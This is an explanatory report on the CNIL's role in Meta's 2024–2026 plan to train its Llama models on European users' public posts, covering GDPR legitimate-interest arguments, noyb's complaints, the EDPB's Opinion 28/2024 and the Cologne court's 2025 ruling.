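# The CNIL and Meta's use of European users' data to train AI, 2024 to 2026

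## Meta's 2024 plan and the authorities that could act on it

In May 2024 Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, began telling its European users that it would train artificial intelligence (AI) on what they had posted publicly. It did not ask for their consent. The training was for Llama, Meta's family of large language models. Meta paused the plan in June 2024, revised it, and started training on 27 May 2025. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Meta for the whole European Union because Meta has its EU headquarters in Ireland, so France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), took part in the case but did not lead it. The CNIL worked with the DPC, advised users on how to object, and received one of eleven complaints from noyb, a privacy group in Vienna led by the lawyer Max Schrems.

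### What Meta planned to use

Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) of its plan in March 2024. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the company wanted to train AI on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The DPC raised questions and Meta delayed the launch. By late May the DPC considered its questions answered, according to a statement quoted at length in The Journal's *Facebook will soon use your photos, posts and other info*. Meta had agreed to notify users inside its apps, publish more explanation, offer an objection form, and leave four weeks between the notice and the first training.

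Meta sent the notices from 22 May and planned to start training on 26 June. Stefano Fratta, who worked on privacy policy at Meta, wrote in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024) that the company had sent more than two billion in-app notifications and emails by 10 June. Fratta said Meta planned to train on Europeans' posts because its models would otherwise not properly understand European languages, places and cultural references.

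Meta's descriptions of the plan's scope do not quite match. It gave the DPC the narrowest one, under which it would use only "posts not comments", only posts that users in the EU were sharing publicly at the time of training, and nothing from the accounts of under-18s. On that wording, a user who switched an old post from public to private before 26 June would have taken it out of the training data. Meta's announcement of the notices, *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*, also named public posts and public photos with their captions, but added that the company might later use what people type to its AI features or to a business. Fratta's post of 10 June included public comments, although eleven days earlier Duboust (2024), in *Meta will soon use your public posts to train its AI*, had reported the DPC's assurance that comments were excluded. This may have been loose drafting,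 or Meta may have changed its mind. The plan it carried out in 2025 did include comments, as the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) records.

The new privacy policy had even broader wording. noyb's complaint to the CNIL quotes a passage in which Meta claimed an interest in developing and improving "artificial intelligence technology", for its own products and for third parties. noyb found no definition of that technology in the policy's 127 printed pages, and no limit on the age of the data. On a companion page about generative AI, Meta ruled out using private messages with friends and family. That exclusion did not cover messages to businesses, and The Decoder's *Users from the EU can opt out of Meta's AI data use* lists these, along with audio and comments, among the material that Meta claimed it could use.

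This does not necessarily mean that Meta intended to train on customers' chats with businesses in June 2024. Fratta described using such chats as a future possibility, and the scope that Meta gave the DPC excluded them. But Meta's privacy policy, which should tell users what the company may do with their data, did not include the limits that Meta had described to the DPC. noyb based much of its complaint on this discrepancy.

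People had less control over information about them in other users' posts. Meta told users that it might still process a photo of them or a caption naming them if someone else shared it, even if they had objected or had no account. A separate form covered such material, but success was not guaranteed, according to The Irish Times' *Meta wants to use your Facebook and Instagram data to train AI*.

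### Consent, or a right to object

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. It allows a company to process personal data only if the company has one of six legal bases. The dispute over Meta's plan was about two of them.

Consent means a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, made by a statement or some other clear action, so silence does not count. If Meta had chosen consent as its legal basis, it would have needed an opt-in, asking each user and leaving out everyone who did not reply.

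Legitimate interest, in Article 6(1)(f), allows a company to use people's data without asking them, provided that its interest is lawful, that it needs the data, and that people's rights do not outweigh the interest. People can opt out by using their right to object under Article 21. Unlike consent, legitimate interest therefore covers the data of people who do nothing, including the owners of dormant accounts who may never see the notice.

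The right to object also has conditions. Someone who objects to direct marketing does not have to give a reason, and the company must stop. For other uses based on legitimate interest, Article 21 requires grounds relating to the person's "particular situation", and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Meta's 2024 form therefore asked users to explain why they objected. The notice said that "if your objection is honoured, it will be applied going forwards", which left open whether Meta might refuse. Fratta later wrote that Meta was honouring all objections from Europeans, and that anyone who objected before training began would be left out of that round and later ones. An objection after the start would affect only future training, so 26 June was a more serious deadline than the usual effective date for a change of terms.

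Meta broke no rule merely by choosing legitimate interest over consent. In *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a consultation draft, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities agree common positions and settle disputes, wrote that companies should neither treat legitimate interest as a "last resort" nor choose it automatically. Two months later, in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB (2024) noted that the GDPR does not rank the legal bases. Both texts came after Meta's announcement, but the regulation they interpret had not changed. The question was therefore whether Meta's plan met the test for legitimate interest.

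The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) explains the three steps of that test to AI developers. The test could apply, for example, to a holiday photo that a woman in Lyon posted publicly on Facebook in 2012, when she was already an adult.

1. **The interest must be legitimate**, meaning lawful, clearly defined and real rather than speculative. Meta's interest in her photo would be a commercial one, an AI product that recognises European places and understands a French caption, and this would probably pass.
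2. **The processing must be necessary**, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive way would do. Here Meta would have to show that it needs a photo of a recognisable woman, and that licensed pictures, blurred faces or a smaller collection would not be enough.
3. **The effect on people must not be disproportionate**, given what they could reasonably expect. She made the photo public, which counts in Meta's favour, but she did so to show it to other people, and in 2012 she could hardly have foreseen that it would train a generative model.

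Most of the disagreement is about the third step. The CNIL lists a person's privacy settings, her relationship with the company and the kind of service she was using as signs of what she could expect. It treats a notice from the company as only one indicator, so the two billion messages are not enough to establish what users could expect. It also gives less weight to an interest that the company has defined too broadly, and a phrase like "artificial intelligence technology" risks being too broad. A company can help tip the balance in its favour by adding safeguards beyond those the law already requires, for instance by anonymising the data soon after collection.

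The photo presents a further difficulty if it shows her in a hospital bed or at a religious ceremony. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal health, religion, political opinions and some other sensitive matters unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Simon McGarr, an Irish solicitor, raised this objection to Meta's plan in The Journal. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". It might apply to her own post, but it is much harder to see how it could apply to the same picture posted by a friend.

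### Why Dublin leads on a complaint made in Paris

*Meta faces complaints in 11 countries over data use for AI* (Kroet, 6 June 2024) reported that the eleven complaints went to authorities in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. Ten of these authorities could receive a complaint about Meta but could not take charge of it.

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment leads on the company's cross-border processing and is its only point of contact for that processing. For Meta, this is the DPC. Another authority may handle a case itself if the case substantially affects people only in its own country, but Meta's plan covered the whole EEA. If someone in France complained to the CNIL about the plan, the CNIL would be an "authority concerned", both because it had received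 a complaint and because the plan was likely to affect many people living in France.

The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) briefly describes the next steps. The CNIL first contacts the company. If that does not resolve the complaint, it passes the file to the lead authority, which investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. Article 60 gives them four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within a month, and the lead authority must follow the result. The CNIL would adopt the decision itself only if the authorities dismissed the complaint, in which case it would issue the dismissal and notify the complainant.

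The other authorities therefore have real power over a draft decision, but only after the lead authority submits one. The GDPR requires it to do so "without delay" but sets no specific deadline. In the meantime, the others can exchange information with the lead authority and send it formal requests for assistance, which it must answer within a month. Any authority can also ask the EDPB for an opinion on a question of general importance, as the DPC did in September 2024.

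According to its report, the CNIL passed on more than 230 cross-border complaints in 2025 and answered more than 600 requests from its counterparts. It also examined nine draft decisions from other European authorities that concerned people living in France. The nine drafts and the 230 complaints are not the same cases, since a file can take years, but the CNIL evidently gets to comment on a foreign draft much less often than it sends a complaint abroad.

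The CNIL probably knew of Meta's plan before noyb complained. The DPC said in May 2024 that it had been sharing information with its EDPB colleagues during its talks with Meta, and Fratta wrote that the European authorities had known since March. Neither statement mentions a response from the CNIL, so they don't show whether it agreed to the plan.

### The urgency procedure

Under Article 66 of the GDPR, an authority concerned that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may, in exceptional circumstances, adopt provisional measures at once, without waiting for the lead authority's draft decision. It must tell the other authorities, the EDPB and the European Commission what it has done and why. noyb asked for this procedure in its complaints, arguing that Meta could not undo the training once it had begun.

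A provisional measure applies only in the authority's own territory and lasts at most three months. If the CNIL had ordered a halt on 26 June 2024, the order would have protected people in France, but not those in Spain, until late September. For a longer-lasting measure, the CNIL would have had to ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision, which the Board adopts within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can also go to the EDPB without first issuing a national order if it believes that the competent authority has failed to act in an urgent situation.

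Normally the authority must show why the matter is urgent, but under Article 61 the law presumes urgency if another authority has not answered a formal request for assistance within a month. Meta announced its plan on 22 May and meant to start on 26 June, so waiting a month would have used up nearly all the time available.

### The CNIL

France created the CNIL, an independent public authority, by a law of 6 January 1978. According to its annual report, it had 303 staff and a budget of €30.2 million in 2025, and received a record 20,150 complaints. It can inspect companies, order them to comply, and fine them up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Its AI unit, set up in 2023, has six people. The CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, writes in the report that the unit will need to grow, and that the authority has received no extra staff or equipment for its new duties under European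 law.

The CNIL had a limited role in the Meta case because training on Facebook posts falls under the GDPR, which required it to work through the Irish regulator or invoke Article 66. It had more power over large foreign companies in cookie cases. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million, after a complaint from noyb, over advertisements in Gmail and advertising cookies, the small files that track people's browsing. On the same day it fined the Irish subsidiary of the retailer Shein €150 million, also over cookies. It could act alone because the cookie rules come from a separate EU directive, to which the lead-authority system does not apply.

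## The complaint to the CNIL and the pause of June 2024

On 6 June 2024, twenty days before Meta planned to start training, noyb filed a 43-page complaint with the CNIL on behalf of a woman who had received one of Meta's emails. noyb made largely the same case in the other ten countries, working with the national consumer council in Norway.

noyb and Meta did not describe the same plan. When it announced the complaints, noyb (2024) wrote that Meta wanted to use "all public and non-public user data that it has collected since 2007". In the French complaint, noyb argues that most of this data is not public. It lists posts and photos shared only with friends, likes, followed pages, messages to businesses and records of visits to other companies' websites. Yet Meta had told the DPC that it would use only what adults had posted publicly, and noyb itself quotes that assurance early in the complaint.

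noyb relied instead on the privacy policy, which it treated as the text that counts legally, and inferred that Meta could use everything except private messages with friends and family. That is a defensible reading of what the policy allowed. As a description of what Meta would do on 26 June, it conflicts with what Meta told the DPC, and the Data Protection Commission repeated in May 2025 that private posts were not in scope. Several of noyb's arguments are much weaker if Meta trained on public content alone.

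### Legitimate interest and the 2023 ruling

noyb's main argument is that Meta had no legitimate interest that could justify the training. It relies above all on case C-252/21, a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023. The Court held that Facebook users cannot reasonably expect Meta to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service is free. Their interests therefore override Meta's interest in financing itself that way. noyb reasons that AI training must fail too, since it is the more serious intrusion. Advertising uses data internally and temporarily, whereas training is irreversible and may reveal the data to outsiders.

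In the passage noyb quotes, the Court weighs Meta's interest in advertising against the users' interests and finds the users' stronger. noyb overstates this when it writes that the Court found advertising not to be a legitimate interest at all. The passage supports noyb on the balancing step of the test, but not on whether Meta has an interest in the first place. The case also covered records of visits to other websites, which are more intrusive than public posts. The ruling helps noyb most on users' expectations, because people who joined Facebook in 2007 could at least have known that it sold advertising, but had much less reason to expect that their posts would train an AI model.

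noyb also argues that Meta fails each step of the test separately. On the first step, it says that Meta named a means and not an interest: someone may want to go to Paris and take a plane, but the plane is not the aim. It adds that the GDPR's own examples of legitimate interests are mostly defensive, such as preventing fraud or securing a network, and that making money is not enough. The GDPR's recitals also mention direct marketing, however, so a commercial interest can qualify.

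On necessity, noyb points out that Meta and others had already built AI systems with much less data, often from publicly accessible sources. The comparison is awkward because Meta told the DPC that it would use public content. Fratta had cited regional languages and culture, and Meta later argued that without local data it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". These arguments explain why the posts would be useful, but do not establish that no less intrusive source would work as well, which is the test in the passage of C-252/21 that noyb quotes.

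For the balancing step, noyb lists further factors against Meta, including its market power and the unreliability of AI systems. It also argues that Meta had collected much of the data unlawfully, with invalid consent before May 2018 and without a proper legal basis from then until at least November 2023. It compares the plan with surveillance cases in which the Court ruled against the blanket storage of communications records, even to fight crime. Those cases were about private communications, so the comparison works only if noyb is right about the scope.

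Fratta wrote that legitimate interest struck "the most appropriate balance" for using public data at the scale AI training requires. He also wrote that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. He did not discuss the 2023 ruling. The DPC took no public position on the legal basis when Meta paused.

### A purpose that covers anything

The GDPR requires a company to collect data for a specific purpose and restricts later uses that are incompatible with it. noyb argued that "artificial intelligence technology" is not a purpose, and listed systems the phrase would cover, including photo filters, bot detection, credit scoring, hiring decisions, political influence and military drones. Its last example was a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, a well-known thought experiment about AI. noyb had no evidence that Meta planned most of these uses, but did not need any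 to argue that the policy ruled out none of them.

Meta did state a narrower purpose outside its privacy policy. Fratta wrote in a blog post four days later that the company wanted to train the large language models behind its AI features, and the DPC described the plan in similar terms. This answers the worry about drones but does not fully answer the legal objection, because a blog post does not change the privacy policy.

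### The email and the objection form

noyb's third argument is that Meta discouraged people from objecting. The complaint documents what happened to someone who started from Meta's email:

1. The email arrived under a subject line that translates as "We are updating our Privacy Policy as we develop Meta's AI". It had no prominent button for objecting, although Meta often uses large blue buttons in its marketing emails.
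2. The link to the objection form contained a code that identified the recipient. Meta could therefore have registered an objection with one click, as newsletters do with "unsubscribe", but it asked her to log in. The link to the explanatory page also led to a login screen, although that page was otherwise public.
3. After logging in, she landed on her news feed and not on the form. She had to go back to the email and click the link again.
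4. The form required her country, her email address and her reasons for objecting. Meta already had her email address and knew from her account whether the GDPR applied to her.
5. Meta usually approved the objection within a minute. In a test by noyb, it took 50 seconds to approve one that gave "no reasons given" as its grounds.

noyb overstates one detail. A heading in the complaint claims that the subject line contained no hint of AI, but the line it quotes names Meta's AI. The subject line did leave out the right to object, which the body of the email mentioned, according to heise online's *AI training with user data*.

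Meta approved an objection in 50 seconds even though it gave no reasons, so it can hardly have been weighing people's reasons. noyb concludes that the field asking for them served only to put people off. For people who completed the form, it worked as an unconditional opt-out, which is more than the law required Meta to offer.

Fratta replied that people could reach the form in three clicks, that it had fewer fields than other generative AI companies' forms, and that Meta had written it for people with a lower reading age. Three clicks may be right for someone already logged in, but noyb documented a longer route. Fratta gave no figure for how many people had objected. In 2025 the Data Protection Commission listed an easier form and in-app forms among Meta's improvements, so noyb's criticism was probably partly justified.

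Meta had a second form, for personal data from outside its own services, linked near the end of a long information page. According to noyb, a person had to find her data in an AI system's output, upload a screenshot and explain her concern. She could use the form to complain about an answer that contained her data, but not to keep scraped data out of training.

### Poor information and data that Meta could not separate

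noyb's fourth argument is about the information itself. Meta published no summary of what had changed in the policy, did not state how long it would keep the data, and identified the recipients only as "third parties". The policy also mentioned AI research under a heading about innovating for the social good, while the table of legal bases referred to Meta's own interests and those of third parties. Fratta answered that Meta was more transparent than its competitors and had notified people directly. Neither point changed the policy, which was what noyb was complaining about.

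noyb's fifth argument is that Meta could not separate the data it might lawfully use from the rest. Meta had conceded part of this in its warning about other users' photos and captions. For sensitive data, noyb cites a case brought by Schrems, in which Austria's Supreme Court noted that Meta's processing did not distinguish sensitive data from other data. noyb infers that the same would be true of AI training. That is plausible but unproven, because a company can filter a training set even if its other systems don't distinguish the two.

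noyb also doubts that Meta could separate Europeans' data from everyone else's. It bases this on confidential documents from a dispute over data transfers to the United States, but it blacked out the relevant passages in the published complaint, so readers cannot check them. Meta's promise to leave out under-18s and people who objected implies that it could at least sort content by account. That would not catch a friend's caption about someone's illness. Fratta did not mention sensitive data at all.

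### Training that cannot be undone

noyb's last main argument is that people would lose their right to have data erased once Meta had trained on it. It writes that Meta itself had declared the training irreversible. Meta's notice was narrower, since it limited only the effect of late objections, though for someone who objected in July the result might be the same. Fratta replied that a model is not a database of each person's information and is not designed to identify anyone. He did not explain how Meta could remove a person's data from a trained model.

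The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) agreed with noyb on this point. On 12 June it advised users who did not want Meta to use their data to object before 26 June, because training a large language model on personal data "cannot simply be reversed" (HmbBfDI, 2024). Meta also releases Llama openly, so it could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. The risk that unlawful training might be impossible to reverse was noyb's best reason for asking the authorities to act quickly, since an unnecessary halt would have delayed Meta by only a few months.

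### What noyb asked the CNIL to do

noyb made four main requests:

- an urgency decision under Article 66 to stop the training before it began;
- a full investigation, in which the CNIL would obtain Meta's legitimate interest assessment, its data protection impact assessment and its register of processing activities, and find out how Meta would separate the different kinds of data;
- a ban on using personal data for undefined AI technology without opt-in consent;
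- a fine, for which noyb named no amount.

noyb told the CNIL that it could not expect the DPC to act. It alleged that the DPC had probably agreed the plan with Meta, and counted eight cases in which the EDPB had had to make the DPC meet its legal obligations. Its evidence for an agreement was the DPC's statement in May that Meta had addressed its enquiries. That suggests the DPC had no outstanding objection at the time, but it falls short of formal approval. The Data Protection Commission later wrote that it had identified problems with the plan and raised them with Meta.

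The CNIL was unlikely to accept that AI training always needs consent. On 10 June it opened a consultation on guidance for AI developers. According to *Meta Under Fire* (2024), the CNIL acknowledged in it that developers often rely on legitimate interest, and stressed the conditions and safeguards this requires. The guidance was general, so it did not settle whether Meta met those conditions.

### Why Meta paused

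On 12 June, two days after Fratta's post, noyb sent the CNIL and other authorities a follow-up letter. In its log of the Italian case, noyb describes the letter as a response to "Meta's misleading statements to the public".

On 14 June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on European users' data. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) welcomed "the decision by Meta" in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) and attributed it to intensive engagement between the two. Meta presented the pause less as its own decision. In an update to Fratta's post, it wrote that it was disappointed that the DPC had asked it, "on behalf of the European DPAs", to delay the training, and called this a step backwards for European innovation. Meta also postponed the European launch of its Meta AI assistant. The delay would also give it time to deal with requests from the British regulator.

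noyb (2024) called the pause a preliminary win and credited its eleven complaints and pressure from other authorities, which it believed had forced the DPC into a "U-turn". Schrems compared Meta's decision to withhold its AI products with "collective punishment", since the company could have launched them by asking for consent. He also noted that Meta had not changed its privacy policy, so nothing in it bound the company to the pause.

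The immediate cause of the pause was the DPC's request, according to both Meta and Reuters' *Meta pauses AI models launch in Europe due to Irish request* (2024). It is harder to explain why the DPC made the request. In late May the DPC had considered its questions answered, and on 10 June Meta was still defending the plan in public. The DPC had been in talks with Meta since March, so the talks alone do not explain the change of course within those few weeks.

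Pressure from the other authorities is the most likely explanation. Meta's phrase "on behalf of the European DPAs" suggests that the DPC was passing on their concerns, and *Meta Under Fire* reports that they were still discussing whether Meta needed consent. The complaints probably added to the pressure, because each authority now had a formal request to use its emergency powers and a deadline less than three weeks away. But the pressure had begun before noyb filed them. Norway's authority had publicly called the legality of Meta's approach "doubtful" two days earlier, on 4 June. Neither the DPC nor Meta mentioned the complaints when announcing the pause, and there is no public record of what the CNIL told the DPC that week.

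### What became of the complaint

The pause also ended the attempt to get an emergency order in France. In its log of the French case, noyb (2024) recorded on 21 June that there would be no urgency procedure because Meta had paused, and that the complaint was "still being investigated". The CNIL could hardly have justified an emergency measure against training that was no longer about to happen. But the pause left the legal question open, as the HmbBfDI (2024) pointed out on 27 June.

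Other authorities also declined to use the urgency procedure. Hamburg's authority told noyb on 17 June that it would not consider one, according to noyb's log. Austria's authority declined in August because Meta had already stopped and because a complainant has no right to demand the procedure, according to noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. Spain's authority sent its file to Dublin on 3 July, Italy's on 31 July and Austria's on 30 August. The Dutch authority told noyb on 2 September that it had done the same.

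The complaint that noyb had filed directly with the DPC took much longer. noyb's log lists a preliminary draft decision in April 2025 and a decision on 16 March 2026. noyb marks the case as "Lost" but doesn't give the DPC's reasons. It also lists the Spanish complaint as lost.

It is not publicly known whether the French complaint was later transferred to the DPC, decided or withdrawn. The CNIL probably sent it to the DPC under the usual procedure. If so, the CNIL would still have had to issue any dismissal itself.

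## The European opinion and Ireland's review of the revised plan

On 4 September 2024, almost three months after Meta paused, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion, telling the Board that national authorities had no common position on training AI models with personal data. The Board's chair extended the usual eight-week deadline because the subject was complex, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, the Irish commissioner Dale Sunderland expected the opinion to help the DPC talk with companies before they launched models in the EU and handle the many AI complaints it had received.

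The DPC had asked about AI models in general. The Board answered by giving the authorities a framework for judging individual cases and did not assess Meta's plan.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if Llama were anonymous, a person whose posts Meta had used could not rely on the GDPR to have her data erased from the model. Fratta had argued in 2024 that a model is not a database of each person's information, and the EDPB agreed with him only in part. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepted that models usually hold no separate records of people, only parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But it added that those parameters can "absorb" personal data, which someone may later be able to extract.

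The Board therefore set a strict test. For every person in the training data, there must be only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

Anonymity is hard to show for a model like Llama, which outsiders can download. The Board noted that an authority might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. Output filters may stop a chatbot from repeating someone's address, but they may do nothing against a person who has the model and attacks it directly. A model that withstands known attacks in testing may also fail against a new one. If a company's documents do not support its claim of anonymity, an authority may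 find that it has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. In July 2025 the CNIL cited the opinion when it told developers that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data.

### Legitimate interest in training

The Board confirmed that a company may rely on legitimate interest to train a model if it passes the three-step test. For example, it said that developing a conversational agent to assist users, which was also Meta's aim, may be a legitimate interest. It told authorities to assess necessity by considering the amount of personal data and whether the company could reach the same goal with less or none.

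The balancing step was more difficult for Meta. The Board wrote that people do not necessarily expect AI training just because a company mentions it in a privacy policy. It also cited the Court of Justice's 2023 Bundeskartellamt ruling on "product improvement", another purpose for which Meta had claimed a legitimate interest. The Court did not rule that interest out, but doubted that it could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it.

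The EDPB suggested safeguards that could help a company pass the balancing test, such as replacing names in the training data with invented ones, leaving some time between collecting the data and using it, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts. It also suggested deleting data on request even where the GDPR would not require it, and letting people report when a model reproduces their data. These were only examples, and the Board did not promise that any combination would be enough, but they gave Meta a fairly clear idea of what to add to its plan.

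### If the training was unlawful

noyb had warned in 2024 that nobody could undo the training. The Board answered that authorities can order a company to erase the unlawfully used data, the whole training set or even the model, as long as the order is proportionate. In deciding this they may consider the cost and technical difficulty, and whether the company could retrain the model instead. So an authority can act after the training, but it may find an order to delete a finished model harder to justify than an order not to start.

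The consequences for later use depend on what remains in the model and who uses it:

- If the company that trained the model goes on using it, and it still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the later use is unlawful too. Where the company relies on legitimate interest for that use, the unlawful training counts in the balance.
- If another company uses such a model, it should first check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. A French firm that built a product on Llama could not simply ignore a ruling against Meta.
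- If the company has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it. Authorities can still penalise the training itself.

A company could therefore train a model unlawfully and still keep it, if it could prove that the model was anonymous. The anonymity test is strict, so this is less of a loophole than it first appears.

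The Board's analysis left out impact assessments, sensitive data, and whether a company may reuse data it collected for another purpose, among other subjects. Leaving out sensitive data was probably the most serious omission for Meta's case. The Board only recalled the Court's rule for mixed data that a company collects in bulk and cannot separate at the time. Under this rule, if the set contains even one sensitive item that no exception covers, the company may not process any of it. Applied literally, the rule could prohibit training on almost any large collection of social media posts.

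### The plan of April 2025

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May. According to a ruling on the plan by the Higher Regional Court of Cologne (OLG Köln), Meta would use people's interactions with its AI and what adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including profile pictures, comments, Marketplace reviews, activity in public groups, and photos, videos and audio with their metadata. Meta told Facebook users by email that the public material went back to the day they had created their accounts.

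The revised plan included comments and AI conversations, so it covered more data than Meta had described to the DPC in 2024, but it also had more safeguards.

### The Irish review and the other authorities

After the EDPB published its opinion, Meta reassessed its proposal and sent the DPC new documents. The DPC reviewed them, received feedback from other European authorities and made recommendations to Meta. On 21 May, six days before training was due to start, the DPC listed Meta's changes. Meta had improved the objection form, kept it open for more than a year and given users longer notice. It had told users how to make all their published posts private, which would keep those posts out of training. It had also added measures to de-identify the data, and filters for both the training data and the model's outputs. It had updated its legitimate interest assessment, its data protection impact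 assessment, and an assessment of whether training was compatible with the purposes for which it had collected the data.

The DPC also required Meta to report on how well these safeguards worked. It expected the report in October 2025, by which time Meta would have been training for about five months.

The DPC wrote in its statement that Meta had been responsive and that it would continue to monitor the company, but it did not find the plan lawful or decide that Meta had passed the legitimate-interest test. The statement was also not a draft decision of the kind that the DPC must submit to the other authorities under Article 60, so the CNIL had nothing to formally object to.

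The CNIL was one of the authorities that could comment on Meta's proposal, but the DPC did not name those that did, and there is no public record of what the CNIL told it. The CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), a summary of responses to its consultation on AI guidance, mentions its active part within the EDPB in drafting European guidelines on web scraping and on how the GDPR fits with the EU's AI Act. This work makes it likely that the CNIL had views on Meta's plan, but does not show whether it wanted the DPC to be stricter.

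### What the CNIL recommended to developers

The CNIL's guidance for AI developers is the best available indication of those views. Its consultation on the June 2024 draft had received 62 contributions by October, including 28 from companies and three from civil society associations. Some civil society representatives wanted the CNIL to require consent, while some companies wanted it to state more clearly that commercial interests can be legitimate.

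The companies got that statement in the final version of June 2025. The CNIL also refused to rank consent above legitimate interest, citing the EDPB's opinion. But it added that a developer will need consent if it cannot meet the conditions for legitimate interest, and that a purely commercial interest weighs less than one society shares. It asked developers of general-purpose models to specify at least whether their aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the company.

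The table compares Meta's 2025 plan with the safeguards in the English version of the CNIL's guidance, *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests to develop an AI system* (2026).

| Safeguard that the CNIL recommends | Meta's 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| An easy opt-out before training, at the person's discretion | Largely present: an objection form in the apps and about six weeks to use it |
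| Wide publicity beyond the legally required notice | Partly present: a press release, emails and in-app notifications |
| Early anonymisation or, failing that, pseudonymisation | Partly present: Meta de-identified data, but not to the point of full anonymity |
| Measures against memorising and reproducing personal data | Present in some form: filters on the training data and outputs |
| Regular retraining, so that later requests take effect | Partly present: Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave data that people wanted deleted out of future training |
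| Publication of the impact assessment | Not among the measures that the DPC listed |

Meta had most of these safeguards in some form. The table can't show how well they worked, which is what the DPC wanted to learn from the October report.

One of the CNIL's examples is close to Meta's plan. A social network wants to train a chatbot that helps people search users' posts. It uses only posts that people have clearly made public, leaves out private conversations and account information, and lets users opt out in advance through a notice on its homepage. The CNIL considers that such a network will generally pass the balancing test. If the network never told users about this purpose, it must also check that the purpose is compatible with the original one, as Meta did in its compatibility assessment.

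Meta could cite this example as partial support for its plans. The network in the example exists to make exchanges freely accessible, and its chatbot searches those exchanges. Meta wanted to train a general-purpose model on posts from networks where much of the content is personal. It also planned to use conversations with its AI, which are not public posts, although the CNIL accepts that people's expectations may differ when the service itself runs on AI. The CNIL did not apply the example to Meta, and finished the guidance only after the training had begun.

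### Attempts to stop the training

noyb announced on 14 May that it was sending Meta a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to drop the plan. Meta went ahead.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), which relied on press reports, the Hamburg data protection authority opened an urgency procedure shortly before the training was due to start and gave Meta until 26 May to respond. It intended to prohibit training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months, but did not impose the ban.

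By then Hamburg's disagreement with Meta was narrower than its threat of a ban suggested. At a hearing in Cologne on 22 May, its commissioner accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that the training was, in principle, necessary, but had doubts about especially intrusive details such as number plates and credit card numbers. They disagreed mainly over what users could expect. Hamburg thought users could foresee this use only for material they posted from about 27 May 2025, the day the training began, and not for anything already on the platforms.

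### The Cologne ruling

The hearing was part of a case brought by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Heise online's *Urgent decision* reported that the organisation sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May. The OLG Köln rejected the application on 23 May, after a summary review in which Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than not. The application covered only what users had published, so the court did not rule on conversations with Meta AI.

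On legitimate interest, the court accepted that Meta needed large amounts of users' data to adapt its AI to regional customs. The consumer organisation had suggested anonymised data, synthetic data or conversations with Meta AI as alternatives, but the court found none reliable enough. It found that users could expect AI training only on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to start. Meta had made its intention clear by announcing that plan, even though it then paused.

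Most of the material was older, but Meta won on that too. The court reasoned that users could protect old posts by making them private or objecting, that the posts were already visible to everyone, and that Meta had reduced the risks by de-identifying the data. Because users could not have foreseen this use when they posted, the reasoning relied heavily on their ability to opt out. Under it, Meta could train on the holiday photo that the woman in Lyon posted in 2012 unless she made it private or objected.

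That reasoning is weaker for people who appear in someone else's post, because they cannot object on the account holder's behalf. The court acknowledged this and added that schools, nurseries and businesses could not object for their accounts. It still considered the intrusion fairly small, partly because a detail that occurs only once in a huge training set is unlikely to reappear unchanged in an answer.

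The court also gave the European authorities more credit for Meta's safeguards than the documents support. It saw no reason to depart from measures that it said the EDPB had developed over several months with Meta's project in mind. But the EDPB had offered general examples without assessing the project, and the DPC had made the recommendations to Meta.

#### Sensitive data and the Digital Markets Act

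The court was certain that the training data would include sensitive information. It held that users had "manifestly made public" what they posted about themselves, but that this exception did not cover what they posted about others. Under the strict rule the EDPB had restated, this should have been enough to prohibit the training.

The court avoided that result by holding that the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove her data. It borrowed this idea from a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines. If a friend had posted a picture of the woman from Lyon in a hospital bed, Meta could use it until she asked for its removal, even if she did not know the picture existed. The comparison with search engines is not very convincing, because a search engine can stop showing a result after a request, whereas the court recognised that Meta could remove data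 from a trained model only to a limited extent.

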